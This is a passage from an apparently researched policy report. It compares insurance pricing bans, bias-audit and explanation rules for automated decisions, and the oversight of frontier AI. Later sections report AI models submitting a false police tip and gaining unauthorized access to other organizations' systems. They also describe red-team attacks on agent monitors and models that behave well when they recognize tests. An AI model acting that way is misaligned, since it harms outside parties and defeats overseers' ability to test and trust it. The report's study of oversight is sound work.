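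The history of insurance partly supports them. Los Angeles could not deny its 14.84 percent surcharge on women's pension contributions, whereas examiners had to work much harder to reconstruct Metropolitan Life's practice of paying agents less for selling to black customers. But a formula reveals only the discrimination it contains, and Metropolitan's was in its commissions. In *Manhart* and *Norris*, everyone agreed on what the employer had done and disagreed about whether it was wrong, so proof was not the difficulty there either.

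### Credit records and car insurance

Lawmakers have sometimes refused to accept accuracy as enough to justify a way of setting prices. In the 1990s American car insurers began to set prices partly by customers' credit records, because people with poor records made more claims. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in 2007 that credit-based scores predicted claims. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the political fight over their use in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019).

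She found that many lawmakers wanted to know why a late card payment should matter for driving. Insurers suggested that people who are careless with money may also be careless drivers. That explanation made the link easier to understand but raised another objection, that the same score could belong to someone who overspent or to someone who fell behind after an illness, a divorce or a lost job. A number of states required insurers to allow for such events, and only a few banned credit records from car insurance.

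These lawmakers asked whether customers deserved their prices rather than calling for solidarity, so someone who had simply overspent could still pay more. By that standard, sex should have been among the first factors to go, since nobody deserves a higher premium for being a woman, yet most states kept it. Familiarity may explain why. Credit scores were new to car insurance when lawmakers examined them, while insurers had used sex-based tables since at least 1843.

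### What happened after the bans

The insurers warned of a practical problem, adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave a plan that charges everyone the same price. There was no sign of this in Los Angeles, where the department had charged men and women equally since 1975, but a man had to give up his job to leave the plan. Men in Arizona's plan could take a lump sum and buy an annuity at the men's rate, but they would owe tax on the whole sum at once.

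Even when people have to buy insurance, they may sort themselves by risk through the contracts they choose. Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009), in *Redistribution by insurance market regulation*, modelled a ban on sex-based annuity pricing in Britain, where people with certain pension savings had to buy annuities. Insurers can sell one annuity that pays more in the early years and another that pays more later. People who expect to die sooner, more of them men, tend to choose the first, so insurers can give them better terms without asking their sex. In the model, this undid up to half of the transfer from men to women that the ban would otherwise produce.

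Most Germans have public health insurance, but some may choose a private insurer instead. Huang and Salm (2020), in *The effect of a ban on gender‐based pricing on risk selection*, found that after the European ban women became more likely, relative to men, to switch from public to private cover. Women have higher health costs on average, so private insurers gained a costlier set of customers and the public system was left with a cheaper one. The ban did not affect the difference between men and women in switching back, so the adverse selection came from more women joining private insurance rather than from men leaving it.

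How many people leave also depends on how likely they are to drop cover that is a bad deal for them. *Can premium differentiation counteract adverse selection in the Dutch supplementary health insurance* simulates 25 years of a voluntary market. With one price for everybody, 75 percent of people still had cover at the end if those who expected to lose money on it had a 5 percent chance of dropping out, and 50 percent did if the chance was 10 percent. Separate prices for 28 groups by age and sex raised these figures to 80 and 72 percent. The simulation does not separate the effect of sex from that of age, which probably accounts for much of the gain.

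A single price causes another problem even if nobody leaves. Geruso (2017), in *Demand heterogeneity in insurance markets*, found that men and women with the same expected medical costs differed greatly in how much they wanted health insurance. Charging both the same price leads some people to choose a plan that is too generous for them, or not generous enough.

The ban also shifted costs in ways that some of its supporters may not have wanted. Before the European ruling, British insurers' trade body, the ABI (2010), forecast that women drivers under 25 would pay almost 25 percent more and men of the same age 10 percent less. If those changes would have made their premiums equal, young men had been paying about 39 percent more than young women. The ABI had an interest in the outcome, and its forecast assumed that insurers would find no substitute for sex. Stephen McDonald, an economist, compared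 British car insurance quotes from before and after the ban and reported in 2015 that insurers seemed to be using young drivers' occupations as a proxy for sex.

The bans gave otherwise similar men and women the same terms, but did less to close the gap between the two groups' average prices. European insurers kept selling to both sexes, whereas the Prudential had stopped seeking black customers after the race laws of the 1880s. No large insurer could do without half the population as customers, and the European rule prevented competitors from undercutting it by charging by sex. Neither reason applied to Arizona, which ended its annuities instead of equalizing them.

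## Audits, notices and appeals in rules for automated decisions, 2016–2026

The bans on sex-based rates required insurers to drop one factor. Such a ban is harder to apply to a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of factors, any of which may be a proxy for sex or race. Since 2016, when the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lawmakers writing rules for automated decisions have relied mostly on notices, explanations and rights of appeal. New York City added a compulsory audit. The table shows where the main rules stood in December 2026.

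| Rule | Main duty | Enforcer | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 2016 | Tell people about fully automated decisions and let them contest these | National data protection authorities | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | In force since 2018 |
| New York City's Local Law 144, 2021 | Yearly bias audit of hiring tools, published summary, notice to candidates | City consumer and worker agency | $500–$1,500 per violation per day | Enforced since July 2023 |
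| Colorado insurance law, 2021 | No unfair discrimination through outside data or algorithms | State insurance commissioner | Fines or loss of licence | In force |
| Insurance regulators' model bulletin, 2023 | Written programme for controlling AI | State insurance departments | None of its own | Issued by about half the states |
| EU AI Act, Article 86, 2024 | Explain decisions based on high-risk AI | National authorities | Set by each country | Applies on paper, with little effect before December 2027 |
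| California privacy rules, 2025 | Notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal | State privacy agency and attorney general | Up to about $8,000 per violation | From January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado automated decisions law, 2026 | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | Attorney general | Up to $20,000 per violation | From January 1, 2027 |

### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to choose people for jobs or promotions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains these requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

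The audit centres on one number, which the auditor works out for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule of thumb in the federal hiring guidelines. But the city law sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require employers to act on a gap, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Other job discrimination laws still apply.

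Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, though the employer's real cut-off may be far from the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, giving a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the audit would not show that the interview rate was 5% for women and 15% for men, a ratio of 0.33.

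Missing information matters as much. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. If a group has A known applicants, S of whom advanced, and x more applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

S ÷ (A + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (S + x) ÷ (A + x)

Suppose 20 further applicants in the first example did not state their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected all 20, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33 percent, and their ratio 0.67. If it advanced all 20, the rate would be 50 percent and the ratio 1. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits and found that in the worst case, where every unknown applicant belongs to one group, 70 percent of the true ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the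 figure fell to 28 percent.

### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Their searches and the researchers' later checks turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

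The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The larger difficulty is that nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its own practice. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit may mean a violation or no duty at all.

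Employers also have a reason to keep a bad result private. The fine for failing to publish could in theory reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination suit for much more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. Yet auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

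Gerchick and colleagues gathered a larger set of 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. This conflicts with the earlier count less than it seems to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and one low ratio puts it in the 53 percent. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year.

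DCWP had no power to go looking for violations and relied on complaints. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review of its work up to June of that year. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. The agency found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems for the same companies. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

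These results suggest that a job seeker who suspected a violation in those two years had little chance of getting anyone to act on it. DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to send complaints to the right place, train its staff, interview employers, and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

### Who picks the auditor

The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the result. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor known for harsh reports may get fewer clients. Eleven firms carried out the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One of them reported whether tools "passed" its standards, even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it reported a failure. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have published only the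 audits their tools passed.

The law gives auditors plenty of room to be lenient. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may cover the software alone or the whole hiring process. Employers usually lease their tools, and the auditor they hire often cannot see the vendor's model or training data.

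When an employer has too few past applicants for a sound calculation, the auditor may use invented test data. About 16 percent of the reports used such data, and in at least one the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group the same chance, so the ratios come out close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people. An employer may also post an audit based on pooled data from several companies, even if the data include few or none of its own applicants.

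The best evidence on what would make paid auditors more honest comes from pollution control. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had someone else repeat some of their emissions readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit than auditors hired by the factories, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A hiring audit is harder to repeat than an emissions reading, but the city could assign and pay auditors in the same way.

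Supporters of Local Law 144 can fairly reply that before 2023 the public knew almost nothing about how these tools treated different groups. *Null Compliance* credits the law with creating a market for auditors and making some of this information public. The mortgage disclosure law also began with thin data, and Congress improved it 14 years later. Gerchick and colleagues propose similar changes, including a central public collection of audits, a standard format and a requirement to keep old reports online. These would help outsiders find and compare audits, but the employer would still choose the auditor.

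### Insurance commissioners and AI

Colorado's 2021 insurance law deals with results as well as procedure. It covers insurers' use of outside data about customers, such as credit scores, purchases and home ownership, and of algorithms built on those data. An insurer discriminates unfairly if the data correlate with a trait such as race, using them leads to a disproportionately bad outcome for that group, and the outcome is worse than the group's risk reasonably supports. On a simple reading, if one group pays 20 percent more than another and its expected losses are 12 percent higher, those losses would justify 12 of the 20 points and the insurer would have to account for the other eight. The law therefore accepts part of the defence that the Supreme Court rejected in *Manhart*.

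The state has been slow to put this into practice. Its first detailed rules, in 2023, required life insurers to document their data and models, put senior managers in charge and report every year. In 2025 it extended the rules to car and health insurers. In 2023 the state also drafted a test for racial differences in life insurers' approval rates and prices. Life insurers do not record race, so they would have estimated it from names and addresses. A statistically significant gap of five percentage points in approvals would have led to a search for the factor responsible. By 2025 the state had still not adopted the test, so its officials could check an insurer's paperwork but had no agreed way to measure whether its prices were fair.

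Other states have asked for less. In December 2023 the association of state insurance commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, which reminds insurers that existing laws against unfair discrimination apply to decisions made with AI. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for overseeing and testing its AI systems, including those it buys from vendors, and examiners may ask to see the records. The bulletin sets no impact ratio or other threshold.

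The bulletin sets a weak standard, but insurance regulators have powers that DCWP lacked. An insurance department licenses every company it supervises and can demand files without waiting for a complaint, as New York's did in 2000 when it looked for race-based premiums. An insurer cannot avoid these demands by deciding that its software is outside the rules. An examiner's power to act against a biased model still depends on the state's older laws, which vary widely.

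### Colorado withdraws its AI law

In 2024 Colorado passed a much broader law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and other essentials. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, companies would have had to take reasonable care to keep their systems from discriminating, assess the systems' impact, run a risk-management programme and report known discrimination to the attorney general. People would also have had the right to correct their data and appeal decisions.

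Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations and later postponed it from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that he feared high costs for businesses and for state and local government. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, then challenged the law on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law on April 27, 2026. Polis signed a replacement law on May 14.

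The replacement applies from January 1, 2027. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that it drops the duty of care against discrimination. A company must tell people that it uses an automated system in an important decision, and explain a bad outcome in plain language, including the system's part in it. The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) adds that the explanation is due within 30 days and must tell people how to ask for a "meaningful human review".

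The new law lets people have wrong facts corrected, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that this right excludes opinions, predictions and scores. A rejected tenant could correct an income figure and ask a person to reconsider, much as a borrower can dispute an entry in a credit file, but she could not use the law to find out whether the landlord's software rejects black applicants twice as often as white ones. Colorado repealed the duties aimed at such patterns. People can still sue under the state's discrimination laws, and the software's developer and its user would share liability according to fault. However, a tenant who knows only her own case will struggle to prove a pattern.

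Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, a company has 60 days to correct a violation, unless it was deliberate or repeated.

### Explanations in Europe

The GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such decisions, a person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the regulation's preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, and that scholars have long disputed whether this created such a right.

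The word "solely" creates the main gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the right does much, partly because a company could avoid it by putting a person at the end of the process. The European Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, holding that a bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

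Article 86 of the AI Act covers any decision that an organization bases on the output of a "high-risk" system, in areas such as hiring, education, credit, and life and health insurance, if the decision seriously affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or basic rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*.

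Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not provide for changing the decision. If a bank employee consults a credit score and then refuses an applicant, the applicant could get an explanation under Article 86 but might have no right under the GDPR to contest the refusal, unless the SCHUFA ruling applied. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, calls for explanations detailed enough for people to spot a violation of their rights, including the specific data used and how they led to the result. Article 86 does not explicitly require this detail. It also places the duty to explain on the organization that uses the system, which may know little about how the developer built it.

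It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows that the Act as a whole applies from August 2, 2026, and nothing postpones Article 86. But amendments published in July 2026 delayed the rules that define high-risk systems in these areas, and the duties of their makers and users, until December 2, 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that in practice the right to an explanation has to wait for those rules. A rejected applicant could argue that the right exists now because the list of high-risk uses is already in the Act. The opposing argument seems stronger, because the rule that gives the list its legal effect does not apply yet.

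The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and official guidance. It also reports that several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise some of these systems. Because the amendments left the core duties in place, supporters of the Act can reasonably call them a postponement. Colorado also postponed its law, but later repealed it.

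### Which decisions count

Suppose an employer gives a software score 30 percent of the weight in a hiring decision, references 30 percent and an interview 40 percent. A manager studies all three and is free to decide otherwise. New York's law does not apply, because the interview counts for more than the score. California's rules, as Zweifel-Keegan describes them, apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment, so they do not cover this decision, which the manager makes. The GDPR's right to contest probably does not apply either. Colorado's new law does apply, because it covers any output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

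If the employer raises the score's weight to 45 percent and cuts the interview's to 25, New York's law applies too. The candidate cannot see either set of weights. Two employers can therefore use the same software on the same person and have different legal duties to them. Neither has to justify its view of those duties unless an official asks.

Defenders of this approach can point out that companies routinely judge for themselves whether a rule applies to them, and *Null Compliance* accepts that New York's law is normal in this respect. Under credit law, by contrast, a lender has to give reasons for a refusal whether a scorecard or a loan officer made the decision, so it can't avoid the duty by describing its method differently. A similar duty for employers and landlords would be simpler to enforce, though it would also cover small firms that never use software.

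Businesses want Colorado to narrow the coverage of its rules on automated decisions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected in October to the state's draft rules on when a system counts as influencing a decision. It also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replied that such a promise does not bind him. In the same round of comments, EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

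The objection about cost is strongest for small organizations. Colorado's law has no minimum size and covers nonprofits, while California's rules exempt businesses with less than about $28 million in revenue that do not trade heavily in personal data. The Chamber complained that the state had not published an estimate of what compliance would cost. New York's experience is not a usable basis for one, because so few employers there acknowledged that they had to comply.

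## Which remedies fit oversight of the most advanced AI

The rules on automated decisions protect people whom a system has scored, such as job seekers and tenants. Laws on frontier AI mainly concern harm to people who may never have dealt with the company. New York's RAISE Act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model might give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

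Oversight of the most advanced AI doesn't involve sorting people into groups, so the closest equivalent to banning a factor would be a ban on releasing models with a dangerous ability. When the race-rate laws of the 1880s took effect, insurers obeyed them but stopped seeking black customers. A developer could similarly obey a release ban by keeping the model for its own staff, which might leave much of the danger in place. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before any release. For example, a model might tamper with its own successor.

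### Disclosure without a common measure

Published figures changed mortgage lending when every lender counted the same thing, outsiders knew how to read the tables, and a regulator could delay a merger because of the figures. The frontier AI laws only partly meet these conditions.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027. In Europe, a code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Most large American developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter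 on safety and security.

| Rule | Enforceable from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency services office | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | New AI office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million |
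| EU AI Act and code | August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these rules has produced a common format. Each company writes its own framework, sets its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has added thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since its previous report, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026). In the 1860s, by contrast, life insurers could not choose the mortality table Massachusetts used to judge them.

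Outside researchers at Stanford University have tried to supply a common format by scoring companies' disclosures against a fixed list of questions. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI scored zero on disclosing how it acquired the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models, because its documents gave only broad categories such as publicly available information. The scores let readers compare companies' openness, but a company could score well and still have a dangerous model.

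Skilled readers exist, but few work for the states. New York's new oversight office is in the Department of Financial Services (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). That department absorbed the state insurance department, which searched insurers' files for race-based rates in 2000, so it has long experience examining companies but less experience with AI. The office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

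Even an expert can work only with what a company publishes. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and admitted to a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety filter, which a company that only wanted to look good would have left out.

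But the same report also told the public that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version puts the estimate just below two and calls a higher figure plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but only someone with the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

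The sanctions are also uneven. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $1 million in New York and $600 million in Europe. The American laws do not require anyone to approve a model before release. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is closer to an insurance commissioner's power over a licence.

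New York will also keep incident reports out of its public records. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes passing the reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Insurance commissioners began cooperating in a similar way in 1871. Some AI companies would prefer one federal law, as some insurers did then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked Anthropic draft of such a law and doubts that it would be better than no law at all, because it would override so many state rules.

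### From notices of refusal to incident reports

A lender knows whom it refused and why, so the law can require it to send a notice within 30 days. This remedy still works when a bank uses a frontier model to judge a loan, because credit law applies whatever method the lender uses. It doesn't work when a model helps a stranger build a weapon, because there is no applicant to notify and the victims are unknown until the harm occurs. For wider harms like this, the nearest equivalent is to report the incident to the people it affected or to an official.

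One case involved a single event and an identifiable recipient. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic disclosed it in October in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use". According to Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

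The frontier laws would probably not have made Anthropic report any sooner. New York's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and California's is similar. A false tip that hurt nobody falls well below that threshold. For a police department to find out within days, it would need a rule that requires notifying the affected party and has a much lower threshold.

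A deadline also cannot help until the company notices the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in security tests built by the same partner. The partner told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected.

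Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. The scan missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, and in that set they found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 percent, which Claude reviewed. The search found nothing else as serious.

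The fourth case therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, longer than any legal deadline, and came to light because an outsider had asked for the records. Credit bureaus had a similar weakness, since they rarely looked for errors until somebody disputed an entry. But millions of people had a reason to check their own credit files, whereas almost nobody outside an AI company can check its transcripts.

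There is a good argument for keeping incident reports confidential. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, who can avoid some penalties by reporting their own unintentional mistakes. NASA removes the names and publishes the reports so that other crews can learn from them. California's emergency services office will publish anonymized yearly summaries of AI incidents from 2027. But with so few large developers, it will be hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing whose it was.

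### Evaluators inside the companies

State insurance examiners succeeded in checking insurers' reserves because they had every policy record, a fixed formula and power over insurers' licences to sell. Most outside evaluators of AI have had much less. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, which was critical, but did neither. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

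Anthropic had by then announced better terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised a team from METR access much like an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work on company equipment and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

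Anthropic compared the evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had done in September. The critic SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses those ties and had earlier said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not claim to provide meaningful oversight.

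Bank examiners can demand any record and order changes, while METR needs the company's permission to be there. But METR can publish its findings, and bank examiners generally keep theirs secret. Legal power does not guarantee results. When the Federal Reserve reviewed the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank, it found that its examiners had 31 unresolved warnings against the bank, three times the average for similar banks, and had not forced it to act on them.

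OpenAI offered less access than Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares the terms of two of these arrangements with those of Massachusetts's insurance examiners in the 1870s.

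| | Massachusetts examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Every policy record, and visits to head offices | Much like an employee's | Selected models, tests and records for six weeks |
| Publication | State's decision | No company veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | None by the company | Company may require some | Company may request it for non-public information |
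| Pay | State salaries | None from the company | None from the company |
| If the company refuses | It can lose the right to sell new policies | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. This restriction would have severely hampered the New York insurance inquiry of 1905, which relied on officers' testimony. OpenAI did accept that Apollo can disclose when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and that OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

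The limit on Transluce may matter more. The public will learn nothing from Transluce about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo considers internal use one of the main dangers. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over the company, but it is part of the organization under examination.

These terms were a compromise. Both companies had sought control over what outside auditors published, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Companies can also decline outside review. Anthropic did not submit its latest model to the British government's AI institute, which has no power to compel it, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The EU's AI Office is the main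 exception, because the AI Act lets it demand documents from developers of the most capable models and test the models itself.

Pay is less of a problem here than in New York's hiring audits. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. This is the same principle as the fixed fees from a common fund that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. An evaluator that takes no fee can still fear losing its access, and a common fund would not remove that fear.

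### What redaction hides

The most informative test of these arrangements so far is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR saw internal training figures and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

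METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since rivals' speed is one of the dangers oversight is meant to limit, but it would also justify hiding almost anything useful about how a frontier model is made. State examiners avoided this conflict because the reserve ratios they published revealed nothing useful to competitors.

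METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody had the authority to settle the question. Disputes over insurance reserves were easier to settle, because an insurer could contest the standard but not the arithmetic used to apply it.

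Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardized claims that anyone could check, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to escape control. Apollo Research's answer is to have developers state specific claims, which evaluators then try to disprove. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows much of this design from auditing in other high-stakes industries. The claims that Apollo will test at OpenAI include that training did not encourage subversion, and that OpenAI's monitors could detect reasoning about it.

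Such claims are still far vaguer than a reserve ratio, but examiners can find faults before anyone agrees on a formula. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, which a company can fix even if no one can calculate its overall risk.

### Tests that a model may recognize

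An AI model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test, while an insurance policy record is the same whether or not an examiner is reading it. Anthropic's August report lists this problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness, among the limits of its own risk assessment.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 100, and an evaluator runs 500 tests. If the model behaves the same way in tests, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. If it recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only one test in 1,000, and the chance of seeing no misbehaviour rises to 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61 percent. The evaluator would probably pass a model that misbehaves ten times as often in real tasks as in tests.

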